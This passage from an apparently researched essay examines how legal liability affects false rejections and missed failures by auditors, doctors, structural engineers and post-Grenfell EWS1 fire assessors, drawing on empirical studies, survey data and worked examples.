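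In the simple threshold model, lowering the threshold for a warning always catches some additional failures, but in the study auditors warned more often without catching more. According to the paper, the model's prediction depends on auditors being able to judge which clients are close to bankruptcy, and whether they can is an open question. Any decrease in missed failures may also have been too small for the study to detect. If one in ten of the extra warnings had gone to a company that was about to fail, missed failures would have fallen by only about 0.09 points, which is not much more than the smallest detectable change.

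Some details weaken the main finding. There are only 12 circuits, and every company in a circuit faces the same judges. The analysis allowed for related errors within states but not within circuits, which may make the results look more precise than they are. When each company was compared only with itself in other years, the effect on smaller firms remained but was significant only at the 10% level. The effect did survive comparisons with matched clients of the Big 4, and more liberal judges did not make bankruptcy itself more likely.

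*The impacts of federal judge ideology on auditor litigation risk* supports the first steps of the argument. In circuits with more liberal judges, investors were more likely to sue auditors and collected larger payments from them. Clients there were more likely to receive going-concern opinions and paid higher audit fees. The working paper by Gu and her co-authors also found higher fees for clients of both groups of firms, with the larger increase at the smaller firms. Higher fees could pay for more testing, the useful kind of response to liability, but any extra testing did not reduce either type of error in the going-concern opinions. The fees may only have covered the auditors' higher legal risk.

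### The 1995 Act

The strongest evidence that liability helps auditors catch failures comes from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which weakened that liability. Congress passed it in 1995 over President Clinton's veto. The Act required investors to set out specific facts that pointed strongly to fraud before they could demand a defendant's documents. It also meant that an auditor who had not knowingly broken the law would usually pay only its own share of the damages, whereas investors could previously have collected the full amount from it. The Act also added auditors' duty to consider whether a client can stay in business to securities law, which on its own should have produced more warnings.

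In *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (2001), Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan studied companies that had gone bankrupt. They found that auditors were less likely to have issued a going-concern opinion before the bankruptcy once the Act had reduced auditors' liability.

This looks like the reverse of the result for judges, and the study has the advantage that a sample of only bankrupt companies contains many more missed failures than a sample of distressed ones. But the Act applied to the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected auditors to compare with. The late 1990s were also a boom, when money was easy to raise and auditors may have had more reason to believe a struggling client's plans. Auditors were also competing hard for consulting work from the same clients. Since every company in the sample failed, the study cannot show how many needless warnings the Act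 prevented.

Auditors' behaviour changed again while the 1995 Act was still in force and without a comparable change in the rules on lawsuits. Geiger, Raghunandan and Dasaratha Rama reported in 2005 that warnings before bankruptcies had become more common after December 2001, when the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy. Politicians and the press were now blaming auditors for failing to warn investors, and Arthur Andersen soon lost its business. If public blame can change auditors' behaviour this much, some of the earlier decline may also have had causes other than the Act.

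Auditors can also miss errors in the accounts themselves, where liability might work better than it does for going-concern opinions. A research brief from Temple University (2025) describes a test of this using the Audit Interference Rule, which limits an auditor's ability to blame a client's own negligence when a third party sues. States that reject the rule put more of the liability on clients and less on auditors. Between 2000 and 2015, companies in states that rejected it became less likely to restate (correct) accounts they had already published, apparently because the added liability led them to prepare better accounts. This suggests that liability can reduce errors more when it falls on the person who makes the work than on the person who checks it.

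### Caution learned from the neighbours

Auditors may also become more cautious because colleagues nearby have. Blay and colleagues calculated how often auditors in each state issued a first going-concern opinion, using 22,862 audit reports on distressed companies from 2001 to 2011. They then used 6,566 reports to test whether a state's rate in one year affected the reports that smaller firms issued there the next year. A typical increase in the state's rate raised the probability of a going-concern opinion by 0.7 percentage points, or about 6% of the average. They found no such effect for the Big 4.

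In interviews for the paper about why this might happen, seven of eight auditors said they knew about other firms' going-concern opinions on public companies in their own state. Auditors at smaller firms often take training courses with others from the same state, while the Big 4 run their own courses for staff from all over the country. One manager at a small firm said that no client wants to be the first to receive such an opinion.

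The extra warnings did not reduce the share of bankruptcies that auditors missed. In the states with the lowest rates in the previous year, smaller firms issued 110 warnings, and 20 of their clients went bankrupt, 10 of them after a warning. In the states with the highest rates, they issued 306 warnings, and 28 clients went bankrupt, 14 of them after a warning. Auditors therefore missed half of the failures in both groups. Among the companies that survived, 9.0% received a warning in the first group and 13.4% in the second, so false rejections were higher in both number and rate.

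A second test compared changes from year to year. Where a state's warnings had become more frequent, both types of error later increased. The result for missed failures rests on only 31 state-year observations, and the authors advise caution about it. The effect of neighbours' warnings on the number of opinions was no longer significant after 2007.

Blay and colleagues doubt that lawsuits explain the pattern. If auditors were afraid of being sued, they argue, a lower threshold would bring more false rejections and fewer missed failures. Since false rejections increased and missed failures did not fall, they favour a psychological explanation, in which auditors overestimate the chance that their own client will fail because recent warnings nearby come easily to mind. This resembles the result of Blay's earlier experiment, in which pressure changed how auditors read the evidence.

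The pattern of errors is weaker evidence for the psychological explanation than it seems, because fear of lawsuits can produce the same pattern. In a study that measured legal risk directly, smaller firms made more false rejections when judges became more sympathetic to plaintiffs, but missed as many failures as before. The psychological explanation gets better support from the finding that the liability rules of the auditor's state made no significant difference. But the test only sorted states into high and low liability, and news of a local lawsuit could make nearby auditors nervous whatever the rules. The sample also had fewer than a hundred bankruptcies, so a modest fall in missed failures could have gone unnoticed.

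### Protection or independence

Whatever the cause of the extra opinions, Kaplan and Williams's study of stressed companies in litigation found that they seem to be useful to auditors. Earlier work that Blay and colleagues cite found that auditors paid more to settle lawsuits if they had given no warning.

A warning protects the auditor in court mostly if the company fails, and only one in ten of the warned companies went bankrupt within a year. In the other cases, the auditor annoyed a client and gained little. Companies that survive after a warning often change auditors. But Blay and colleagues point out that a failing client is unlikely to bring in much money in future, so losing it may do the auditor little harm. An auditor may also resign to avoid deciding whether to issue a warning.

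Many researchers see a rise in going-concern opinions more favourably, as a sign that audits have improved. The client pays the auditor and usually doesn't want a warning, so an auditor who gives one anyway has shown independence. Gu and her co-authors partly accept this. They think that smaller firms in conservative circuits are too concerned with keeping clients, and that the threat of a lawsuit makes them both more independent and more "defensive". In those circuits, the odds that a Big 4 firm would give a warning were about twice those for a smaller firm, after allowing for differences between their clients. Greater legal risk brought the smaller firms closer to the Big 4.

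Some evidence suggests that money makes auditors lenient. Blay and colleagues found that smaller audit firms were less likely to issue going-concern warnings to clients that paid them relatively more for non-audit services. If this reflects pressure from clients, some extra warnings would correct for that leniency.

Missed failures are a problem for this view. An auditor who had been keeping quiet to please clients would know which of them were in trouble. Once legal risk outweighed the wish to please, the first extra warnings should go to those companies, and missed failures should fall. Neither the judge-ideology data nor the home-state data show such a fall. Geiger and Raghunandan's results do fit this view, since auditors missed more failures after Congress reduced their liability.

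The independence view could also still be right if bankruptcy is a poor measure of the trouble auditors warn about, because a warning can help investors in a company that only came close to failing.

### What stricter auditors cost their clients

An auditor's caution can hurt a company that never receives a going-concern opinion, because auditors also decide how much optimism to allow in the accounts, for example about whether customers will pay. From the early 1970s, many state courts widened auditors' liability to outsiders. Researchers compared companies in those states with companies elsewhere and found that the ones whose auditors faced more liability went on to innovate less, as measured by patents.

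The proposed explanation is that nervous auditors give managers less room to raise the current year's profit through accounting choices. Managers who want to meet a profit target can cut research instead, since research spending lowers this year's profit and pays off only later. In line with this, the effect was stronger for companies under pressure from shareholders or lenders, and for clients of the large audit firms.

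Counts of Type I errors would not include this harm, so the going-concern studies may understate the harm from excess caution. The caution is also harder to call excessive here, because optimistic accounts can mislead investors and some of the lost research may have been poor value. The comparison still held when the researchers left out companies incorporated in Delaware, although that removed nearly 55% of the data and made the estimates smaller. The role of auditors' caution is harder to check, because the main database records audit opinions only from 1988, after New Jersey and several other states had already widened auditors' liability.

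## Auditors who drop risky clients and doctors who avoid risky patients

An auditor who drops or turns away a sound company makes a false rejection before any review. The error rates in the going-concern studies cover only the clients that auditors kept, so they can understate auditors' caution.

Suppose an audit firm has 1,000 struggling clients, of which 900 will survive and 100 will fail. It warns 90 of the survivors, a false-rejection rate of 10%, and misses 50 of the failures. After a wave of lawsuits, the firm drops its 200 riskiest clients. Of these, 140 will survive, 60 of which it would have warned, and 60 will fail, 25 of which it would have missed. Among the clients it keeps, the firm now wrongly warns 30 of 760 survivors, or 3.9%, and misses 25 failures instead of 50, because the other 25 are now with another auditor. But it has either needlessly warned or dropped 170 of the original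 900 survivors, or 19%.

### Which clients auditors drop

American public companies must disclose a change of auditor and state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. Researchers usually compare these two kinds of departure. In *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations*, Krishnan and Krishnan (1997) compared companies whose auditors had resigned with two groups that had dismissed theirs, one matched by industry and year and the other by year alone. The companies whose auditors resigned more often had traits that predict lawsuits, such as financial distress, volatile share prices and an earlier going-concern opinion. They also used an existing model to estimate each company's risk of a lawsuit, and found that resignations were more likely, relative to dismissals, at companies with a higher estimated risk.

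Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, also linked resignations to legal risk, and found that auditors resigned from clients that no longer suited the rest of their business. The mismatch seemed to come more from changes at the audit firm than at the client.

*Client conservatism and auditor-client contracting* (DeFond, Lim and Zang, 2016) gives the clearest figures on the size of the effect. It measures how cautious the clients' own accounts were, meaning how much more readily a company recorded bad news than good news. Investors mostly sue auditors over accounts that hid bad news, so clients with cautious accounts are safer for auditors. One measure of caution combined a company's size, debt and market value, and the other used write-downs and similar charges over three years.

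Between 2000 and 2010, auditors charged the tenth of companies with the most cautious accounts 29% less than the tenth with the least cautious, or 10% less on a second measure of caution. Auditors resigned in 418 (17.4%) of 2,404 changes of auditor. The probability that a change was a resignation was 21 percentage points lower for the most cautious tenth than for the least cautious, which implies roughly 9% rather than 30%. On the second measure, with 611 resignations among 3,117 changes, it was 11 points lower. Riskier clients that kept their auditors also received more needless warnings of failure, but the rate of missed failures did not differ significantly.

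These comparisons show which departures are resignations, but not how often auditors leave risky clients overall. They may also understate avoidance, because an auditor who wants to leave can prompt a dismissal instead of resigning, for example by quoting a fee that the client will refuse to pay. Scholz (2003), in *Auditor Resignations, Litigation Risk and Litigation Experience*, found that resignations and dismissals in the computer industry looked alike, which suggests that some dismissals were effectively resignations.

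Auditors also have reasons besides legal risk to drop clients. Scholz points out that clients likely to cause lawsuits may also be unprofitable to audit. *Client Conservatism and Auditor-Client Contracting* (Zang, Lim and DeFond, 2012), an earlier version of the study of cautious accounts, repeated the tests of fees and opinions in four countries where investors almost never sue auditors, and the results held. Auditors there were presumably protecting their reputations. The researchers had no data on resignations in those countries, so the study does not show whether auditors would also drop risky clients without the threat of a lawsuit.

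### Where the dropped clients go

Most dropped clients find another auditor, often a smaller one. Shu found that companies were more likely to move to a small auditor when their risk of a lawsuit had increased. Raghunandan and Rama (1999), in *Auditor resignations and the market for audit services*, compared 156 resignations with 375 dismissals and found that the six largest firms were less likely to take on a company whose last auditor had resigned, especially if the company was in financial trouble. The difference remained after they controlled for the company's finances, its industry, and its inventory and unpaid customer bills, which are easy to overstate. The large firms seem to have treated the resignation itself as a warning.

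Large firms do accept some of these companies. According to *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations*, they consider when the previous auditor resigned and whether they have the expertise for the job.

*Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* estimates that correcting past accounts greatly increases the odds that a company's auditor will resign, particularly if the correction involves fraud or turns a reported profit into a loss. Companies with more severe corrections then tend to hire smaller auditors.

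When large audit firms avoid risky clients, the companies most likely to fail end up with small auditors, which have less wealth to lose in a lawsuit and so less financial reason to warn about them. Small auditors may know these clients better or charge fees they can afford, but the shift weakens whatever protection liability was supposed to give investors.

### What happened when liability changed

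If the threat of lawsuits makes auditors avoid risky clients, large audit firms' clients should become less risky when legal risk rises and riskier when it falls. *The Riskiness of Large Audit Firm Client Portfolios* tracked the finances of large American firms' clients from 1975 to 1999. It found some evidence that the clients became less risky between 1985 and 1989, as concern about lawsuits grew, and strong evidence of a later decrease in risk.

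In 2008, the Supreme Court's ruling in *StoneRidge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta* made it harder for investors to sue businesses, such as auditors and banks, that had dealt with a company accused of fraud. Brown, Heron and colleagues (2022), in *StoneRidge Investment Partners v. Scientific Atlanta*, used the ruling to test how auditors respond to legal risk, because it reduced that risk without damaging their reputations. The four largest audit firms became more likely to accept clients with a high risk of lawsuits and less likely to drop them. They also charged these clients less. Smaller firms did not change in the same way, and Brown and colleagues note that a risky client gained by a large firm is often one that a small firm has lost.

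The timing is a weakness because the financial crisis also happened in 2008. It could have changed both which companies looked risky and how much audit firms wanted clients' fees.

Britain offers a better comparison group because some audit firms there limited their partners' liability and others did not. Before 2001, one partner's negligence could cost every partner in a British audit firm their personal savings. If a firm had assets of $50 million and lost a lawsuit for $150 million, the partners might have to pay the remaining $100 million themselves. From 2001, firms could become limited liability partnerships, in which only the negligent partners risk their personal wealth.

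Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, compared firms that switched with those that did not, before and after the change. The 38 firms that switched shifted towards publicly traded clients, which are riskier to audit than private ones. The study found no significant change in audit quality, fees or market share, which suggests that some of the earlier avoidance protected partners without improving audits. But firms chose whether to switch, and those with larger businesses and riskier clients were more likely to do so.

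Auditors in the United States again began dropping more clients after the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the regulation of auditors. Bugariski and Ward, in *Auditor resignations before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, cite 210 resignations by the four largest firms in 2004, about 89% more than in 2001. They also cite a 2006 study by Rama and Read, who found that the clients dropped in 2003 were under less financial stress than those dropped in 2001. This suggests that the large firms were resigning over smaller risks than before. Fear of lawsuits may not explain all of the increase, since DeFond and colleagues note that the Act created so much new work in 2004 and 2005 that some firms may have resigned because they were short of staff.

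Large firms also reduced their legal risk by centralising decisions about which clients to accept, according to *The changing relationship between audit firm size and going concern*. Over the same years, they became less likely to issue going-concern opinions to financially stressed clients, while regional firms became more likely to. Centralised client selection may help explain why the largest firms' going-concern opinions did not vary with the politics of local judges. If these firms had already refused the clients most likely to lead to a lawsuit, they had less reason to be cautious with the rest.

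### Why higher damages need not mean more refusals

The audit profession has long argued that heavy liability leaves risky companies without auditors and therefore without investors. *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions* (Laux and Newman, 2009) tests this argument with a model and reaches a more complicated conclusion.

In the model, an entrepreneur needs money from investors for a project and offers an auditor a fee. The auditor spends effort evaluating the entrepreneur and accepts or rejects the job. An auditor that spends less effort rejects more good clients. If the auditor accepts, it chooses how thorough the audit will be, and investors use the result to decide about the project. If the audit fails, the auditor may have to pay damages to investors. It may also bear what Laux and Newman call litigation frictions, such as lawyers' fees and lost reputation, which do not go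 to investors.

Suppose the auditor has a 2% chance of having to pay damages. Raising the damages by $1 million then adds $20,000 to the auditor's expected costs, but it also adds $20,000 to what investors expect to receive. Investors can therefore offer the entrepreneur terms that are $20,000 better, and the entrepreneur can pass this on to the auditor as a higher fee. Nobody is worse off, so the higher damages do not directly make the auditor reject more clients.

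Larger damages also have an indirect effect. They lead the auditor to do a more thorough audit, which helps investors avoid bad projects and makes the entrepreneur's opportunity more valuable. The entrepreneur would lose that opportunity without an auditor, so they raise the fee they offer by more than $20,000. The auditor then has more reason to evaluate clients carefully and rejects fewer good ones.

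Litigation frictions have the opposite effect. Another $1 million in lawyers' fees also adds $20,000 to the auditor's expected costs, but investors receive none of it, so they do not offer better terms. The entrepreneur can still offer a higher fee but has to bear the cost. The job becomes less attractive, the auditor evaluates less carefully, and more good clients are rejected.

A stricter legal system makes both payments more likely. Laux and Newman show that, as a result, the rejection rate falls as liability goes from weak to moderate and rises as it goes from moderate to strong. The profession's argument is correct only for the increase from moderate to strong liability.

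The evidence from 2008 fits parts of the model. When the Supreme Court ruled, shares of the largest audit firms' clients fell about 0.4% relative to other companies, or $14 million for a company worth $3.2 billion. Investors apparently valued the right to collect damages, as the model assumes. The increase in risky clients after the ruling fits a country on the rising side of the U, but it equally fits the simpler view that less liability always means fewer refusals.

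To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study a country where liability started out weak. An insurance underwriter's 1997 index, which Lennox and Li reproduce, rated the threat of lawsuits against audit firms at 15 in the United States, 10 in Britain, 6.2 in Germany and 1 in Pakistan. So the two best studies of falling liability come from countries with unusually high legal risk.

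Competition for clients also limits avoidance, since a client that one firm drops is income for another. *Audit Market Contestability in the Post-2002 Era*, by Doogar, Fargher and Hong, found that after 2002 firms of different sizes competed more for clients, while the four largest also avoided risk more. Charging risky clients higher fees does not always prevent a change of auditor. *Stock price crash risk and auditor-client contracting* found that companies in China with a greater risk of a share-price crash paid higher fees and still changed auditors more often.

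### Is a resignation a useful warning?

Dropping risky clients does some good if auditors mostly leave the companies that deserve it. In *Auditor resignation and risk factors*, Ghosh and Tang found that in the three years after a resignation, companies were more likely to be sued, to have weak financial controls or to lose their stock-exchange listing. Investors seem to know this, since Shu found that share prices fell when auditors resigned, and that the fall varied with the client's legal risk.

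Auditors can be good at identifying risky clients and still drop many sound ones. If 5% of ordinary companies and 15% of dropped companies were later sued, auditors would be choosing better than at random, but 85 of every 100 dropped companies would never have faced a lawsuit. These companies would still have to pay for a new auditor, and their share price would fall. Investors also learn less from a resignation than from a going-concern opinion, because an auditor who issues an opinion has to explain the doubt. The value of a resignation as a warning depends on auditors resigning only for good reasons, and Rama and Read's result suggests that this value declined after 2001.

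### Do doctors leave?

In the model, auditors can accept risky clients because they can charge them more. Doctors usually cannot, because insurers set most fees and pay about the same for a patient likely to sue as for any other. Doctors who fear that a patient will sue must therefore accept the risk, order more tests or refuse the patient. Emergency departments cannot refuse, because federal law requires them to examine everyone who arrives and stabilise those in an emergency.

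The evidence that liability reduces the number of doctors is mixed. Kessler, Sage and Becker (2005), in *Impact of Malpractice Reforms on the Supply of Physician Services*, studied American states between 1985 and 2001. Three years after a state adopted direct limits on liability, such as caps on damages, it had 3.3% more doctors than it would otherwise have had. Most of the increase came from doctors starting practice or postponing retirement rather than moving between states.

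*Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?* (Matsa, 2007) found that caps on malpractice damages had no effect on the supply of doctors for the average resident, but increased the number of specialists in the most rural areas by 10% to 12%. Rural doctors have fewer patients over whom to spread the cost of a lawsuit. Supporters of a 2003 cap in Texas said that doctors had been fleeing the state before it passed and returned in large numbers afterward. *Does Tort Reform Affect Physician Supply?* (Hyman, Silver and colleagues, 2015) found no evidence of either, even in the specialties with the highest risk of lawsuits.

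In Studdert's 2003 survey of Pennsylvania specialists, 42% reported restricting their practice. *Changes in Physician Supply and Scope of Practice During a Malpractice Crisis* (Mello and colleagues, 2007) used the state's insurance records from 1993 to 2002 to examine what doctors did. The share of high-risk specialists who restricted their practice did not appear to rise during the malpractice crisis, although the number of obstetrician-gynaecologists fell by 8% in the three years after premiums increased. The survey and the records can both be right, because a surgeon can turn away a few risky patients without giving up any type of surgery that an insurer would record.

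Doctors leave few records when they turn patients away, so researchers have looked for patients who had trouble getting care. Dubay, Kaestner and Waidmann (2001) found that pregnant women started prenatal care later where malpractice pressure was higher. They estimated that a realistic malpractice reform would reduce late starts by 3% to 6% among Black women and by 2% to 5% among white women. They found no evidence that the delays harmed babies' health.

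Stronger evidence of harm comes from a penalty other than a lawsuit, the publication of surgeons' death rates. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for individual heart surgeons' patients. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons who doubted the adjustment had a reason to avoid the sickest. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that bypass surgery in these states shifted towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes than similar patients elsewhere. Counting deaths only among patients who had surgery would have missed this harm, because it would have excluded those whom surgeons turned away.

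## Overdesign by engineers and caution among building assessors

A beam that is heavier than necessary leaves physical evidence, unlike a surgeon's decision to turn away a patient, and researchers can measure the extra steel from the drawings years later.

One measure of overdesign is a beam's utilisation ratio, the load it carries in the engineer's calculations divided by the largest load the building code allows. Engineers calculate the ratio for each way the beam could fail, such as breaking as it bends or sagging too far, and the highest ratio must not exceed 1. But codes set a minimum strength and no maximum, as Orr, Drewniok and colleagues point out in *Minimising energy in construction*, so a beam with a ratio of 0.1 is as legal as one with a ratio of 1.

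A beam with a utilisation ratio of 1 is still far from collapse, because codes already require engineers to overstate the load and understate the strength of the steel. Codes also start from high loads, typically assuming 2 to 3 kilonewtons of people and furniture per square metre of office floor, while surveys of offices regularly find an average of about 0.5. The ratio therefore measures only the caution that engineers add to the code's.

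### One beam

Suppose a floor beam rests on a column at each end, 8 metres apart, and carries 25 kilonewtons per metre with the code's safety margins included. Its bending moment, the turning effect it has to resist at mid-span, is:

$$M = \frac{wL^2}{8} = \frac{25 \times 8^2}{8} = 200 \text{ kNm}$$

If a design requires a strength of 200 kNm, a beam rated at exactly that has a ratio of required to rated strength of 1. An engineer who prefers some margin and chooses a 250 kNm beam gets 0.8. If the weight of steel rises in proportion to strength, which is a simplification, a fifth of the steel in the stronger beam is unnecessary.

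The next beam carries the same load over only 6 metres, so it needs to resist 112.5 kNm. If the engineer uses the 250 kNm beam there too, because one size is easier to order and harder to mix up on site, the ratio is 0.45 and more than half the beam's capacity is unused. Choosing that beam for the longer span looks cautious, but reusing it here has little to do with caution.

### What the drawings show

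Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, collected the designs of 23 ordinary steel-framed buildings, mainly schools, offices and housing, from three leading British engineering firms. The average utilization ratio of the 10,130 beams they analysed was 0.40, or 0.54 when weighted by mass. In the average building, 39% of the beams had a ratio of 0.2 or less, and only 18% were above 0.8.

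An average of 0.54 by weight means that up to 46% of the steel was unnecessary under the code. Engineers could not have saved all of it, because manufacturers sell beams in fixed sizes. Moynihan and Allwood estimated that a careful designer could average 0.9 and save 36% of the steel. (Dividing 0.54 by 0.9 suggests a saving of 40%, so their figure is slightly low.)

The average of 0.40 is probably slightly low as well. Moynihan and Allwood left out 2,657 beams, most of them because the drawings showed them overloaded, and assumed the engineers had later replaced them with stronger ones. Those replacements may have had high ratios, but even if all the omitted beams had ended up at 0.9, the average would have risen only to about 0.5.

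Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues (2018), in *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases*, repeated the exercise on 27 other British buildings. They entered one floor plan from each into design software, recalculated every beam for which they had enough information, and found that 36% of the steel was unused. Not all of this was waste, since about 6% of the total weight was in beams that tie the frame together or surround lift shafts. These beams carry little of the floor's load but keep the building stable.

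Many beams had a ratio of about 0.8, and very few were above it. Beams that engineers chose with software that models the whole frame averaged 0.76, compared with 0.64 for those chosen by hand. The software therefore removed some of the excess, but engineers using it still stayed well below the limit, even though it could have found the lightest adequate beam in moments.

### Repeated sizes or room for changes

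The two teams disagree about the cause. Moynihan and Allwood blame rationalisation, the practice of sizing a beam for the heaviest load and then repeating it elsewhere to save labour. In Britain, the labour to prepare a beam cost about as much as its steel in 1960 and nearly three times as much by 1990, which made it more attractive to waste steel to save work. The five most common sizes made up about three-quarters of the beams in the buildings they studied. Neighbouring beams of the same size often had very different ratios, as expected if engineers had copied them across the floor.

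They also interviewed an engineer about each building. Several said they had repeated sizes to make buying the steel cheaper or construction faster. One building had an average ratio of 0.90, which its engineer attributed to having had time to design it thoroughly and no late changes.

Dunant and colleagues doubt this explanation. If repeated sizes were the cause, they reasoned, regular buildings should have higher ratios, because one size suits many beams. But the ratio was not related to any of their four measures of regularity, or to the building's price per square metre. Steel fabricators also told them that the discount for ordering fewer sizes was small. They concluded that engineers keep the ratio below 0.8 to protect themselves against changes to the design, and called this "defensive design practices". Unlike defensive medicine, these practices protect engineers from having to redo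 the calculations when a client moves a wall or adds a heavy machine.

Their test of repeated sizes is weaker than it looks. The measures of regularity depend on how the steel is divided among the different sizes, and a building can have few sizes for two reasons. It may be simple, and then its ratios should be high. Or it may be complicated but its engineer repeated sizes anyway, and then they should be low. These effects could cancel out. A ceiling of 0.8 would by itself leave 20% of the steel unused, which is more than half of the 36% but leaves room for repeated sizes to explain some of the rest.

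### What engineers say

Orr and colleagues surveyed 129 practitioners in 2017, most of them structural engineers in Britain, for a research project called MEICON (Minimising Energy in Construction). They emailed about 3,000 people, so those who replied may have been unusually interested in saving material.

One question was the beam problem above, which asked how strong a beam should be if it has to resist 200 kNm. Of the 118 people who answered, 69% chose more than 200 and a quarter chose exactly 200. Excluding the seven who chose too little, the average was 224 kNm, which makes the ratio of required to chosen strength 0.89. That ratio is far above the averages in real buildings, so a deliberate margin on a single beam cannot explain most of the unused steel.

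Another survey question probably comes closer to explaining the excess. Respondents saw a real floor plan with a large number of beams and were asked how many sets of calculations they would do to size them. The possible answers went up to 120, and the median was 10. Of those who explained their answer, 60% said they would group similar beams. Much of the excess is therefore probably in beams that nobody calculates individually, which supports Moynihan and Allwood.

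The question most relevant to liability asked for the main reason why a beam would be stronger than it needed to be. The answers are in MEICON's *Survey of Structural Engineering Practice*:

| Main reason for extra strength | Share of 126 answers |
|---|---|
| The span, load or layout might change before construction | 30% |
| A bit of spare capacity "just in case" | 19% |
| The building might change use later | 17% |
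| Discomfort with a beam that only just meets the code | 10% |
| Distrust of the code's safety factors | 0% |
| Other, mostly standard sizes and ease of construction | 25% |

In MEICON, engineers most often gave late design changes as their reason for overdesign. Nobody appears to have cited blame or insurance, but neither was an option, and an engineer who feared blame could easily have chosen "just in case". Replies to a later question about what might go wrong if codes limited overdesign included the risk of legal action, but MEICON does not report how many people mentioned it.

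The survey also asked engineers whether they would choose loads and sizes differently if they were designing their own house. This is the closest the engineering evidence comes to a change in liability, because engineers who design their own homes have no client to sue them and pay for the steel themselves. Most (63%) said they would do nothing differently. Of the 44 who gave examples of changes, seven would run the beams closer to their limits and three would do the opposite. This counts slightly against fear of lawsuits as the main reason for overdesign, because if it were, many engineers should have said they would use less steel. But the question was hypothetical, and engineers who learned their habits in a profession that worries about lawsuits might keep those habits when designing for themselves.

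### The missing comparison

Structural engineers do face lawsuits. *Professional Liability Insurance Concerns for Structural Engineers* (Hatem, Hunt and Yoakum, 2012) describes professional liability claims as the main risk that engineers insure against, and most of those claims allege negligence. But the engineers in the two British studies all worked under much the same law. Without a comparison group that faced more or less liability, the studies can measure overdesign but cannot show what caused it.

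No study seems to have made that comparison, but one may now be possible in Britain. Since 2022, people whose new homes are badly built have had 15 years to sue instead of six, while the time limits for offices have stayed the same. Researchers could compare the steel in blocks of flats and offices designed before and after the change. They would have to leave out tall blocks of flats, because stricter safety checks on those began at about the same time.

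Overdesign persists because engineers have little reason to avoid it. The client pays for the extra steel, and the frame is only about 10% of the cost of a typical building. MEICON found that engineers face no significant penalty for overdesign and that some people even see it as a merit. When reviewers face almost no penalty for false rejections, a weak motive is enough to produce many of them. Engineers have several reasons to overdesign, including low fees, late changes and the wish to avoid blame, so the amount of overdesign is weak evidence of how strong any one of them is.

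Some of this extra strength may also be justified rather than excessive, since it can let a later owner put an archive where there used to be desks. Strength that comes from repeating member sizes is harder to defend this way, because it is scattered wherever the loads happen to be light.

Most engineers opposed having codes set a maximum strength as well as a minimum, a rule that would directly penalise false rejections. When Orr and colleagues suggested it, 31% of respondents said it was not at all feasible, and many expected it to make design more complicated. If such a limit existed, the median respondent would have allowed beams to be up to 1.5 times as strong as necessary.

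### Fire certificates for external walls

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017 spread through the building's cladding and killed 72 people. Afterwards, mortgage lenders wanted to know whether the outside walls of a block were a fire risk before they lent money on a flat in it. To help value the flats, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) and two lenders' associations designed a form called the EWS1. An expert assessed the wall and either passed it or reported that it needed work. This job was much closer to an auditor's than to that of an engineer who designs a beam and mostly judges their own work. According to the FIA's *Professional indemnity insurance scheme launched for EWS1 assessors* (2022), the form was neither a legal requirement nor an assessment of whether the building was safe to live in.

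RICS's *EWS assessment training programme* says that RICS expected the assessor of a high-risk block above 18 metres to be an incorporated or chartered engineer registered through the Institution of Fire Engineers or with equivalent expertise. Surveyors who had completed RICS's course could inspect and report on the external wall of such a block, but the fire engineer made the overall judgment.

Suppose an assessor thinks a wall has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the assessor wrongly passes it, owners who relied on that pass could claim the £2 million cost of repairs. The expected liability from passing the wall is therefore £20,000, which could easily be more than the assessor's fee. Requiring the repairs would cost the residents £2 million and the assessor nothing.

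British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. If a serious fire in the wall would kill ten people, £2 million of repairs are worthwhile only if they have at least a 10% chance of preventing such a fire. A £100,000 alarm system that would save the same ten people is worthwhile if the chance of such a fire is at least 0.5%. Residents of a block with a small risk would therefore do better with alarms, while the assessor is safest recommending repairs.

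### The argument over lower blocks

Lenders were cautious too. The form was meant for high-risk blocks, but according to *Building safety* (2021), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lenders were asking for it on blocks of all heights and types of construction. The government asked a group of experts, including the former fire chiefs Ron Dobson and Roy Wilsher, whether this was proportionate. The group published its *Independent Expert Statement on Building Safety* in July 2021.

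Their first recommendation was that lenders should not require the form for blocks below 18 metres. Plymouth City Council's *Proportionality in Building Safety* (2021) lists the others, which included trying other ways to manage known risks before rebuilding walls, and giving residents a way to challenge expensive repairs. IFSEC Global's *Buildings under 18m no longer require EWS1 forms after research* reports that the minister commissioned the advice after seeing what Judith Hackitt, who led the official review of building regulations after Grenfell, called "extreme risk aversion". Flat owners had received large bills for unnecessary repairs.

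The government accepted the advice and several large banks promised to review their practices, but campaigners for flat owners were more guarded. The Independent's *Cladding scandal* quotes the group End Our Cladding Scandal as saying "we've been here before". Ministers had already announced in November 2020 that blocks without cladding would not need the form. Lenders don't have to follow ministers' advice, and a lender gains little by being the first to relax its requirements.

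The statement is good evidence that experienced people thought the caution excessive, but much weaker evidence of how excessive it was. The housing secretary supported the statement by pointing to the low number of fires, deaths and fires that spread beyond the room where they started. Those figures mean that most walls that fail an inspection would never have harmed anyone, but the same was true of tall blocks before Grenfell.

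### Insurance for the people who sign

Some assessors responded to the risk by not signing at all. Insurers were reluctant to cover this work, and few professionals would do it uninsured, so the forms were hard to get and some owners could not sell. Auditors have avoided work in a similar way, but auditing had more smaller firms to take the work that others refused.

In February 2021 the government promised to back the insurance. According to the ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2022), the state accepted an unlimited liability, and its actuaries expected losses of about £100 million. The scheme opened in September 2022 for assessments of residential blocks above 11 metres. According to RICS's *New government backed PII scheme for surveyors conducting EWS1*, it was meant to give assessors the confidence to do "proportionate" surveys. In the threshold model, the government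 was trying to reduce what a missed defect cost the assessor, so that assessors would fail fewer sound walls.

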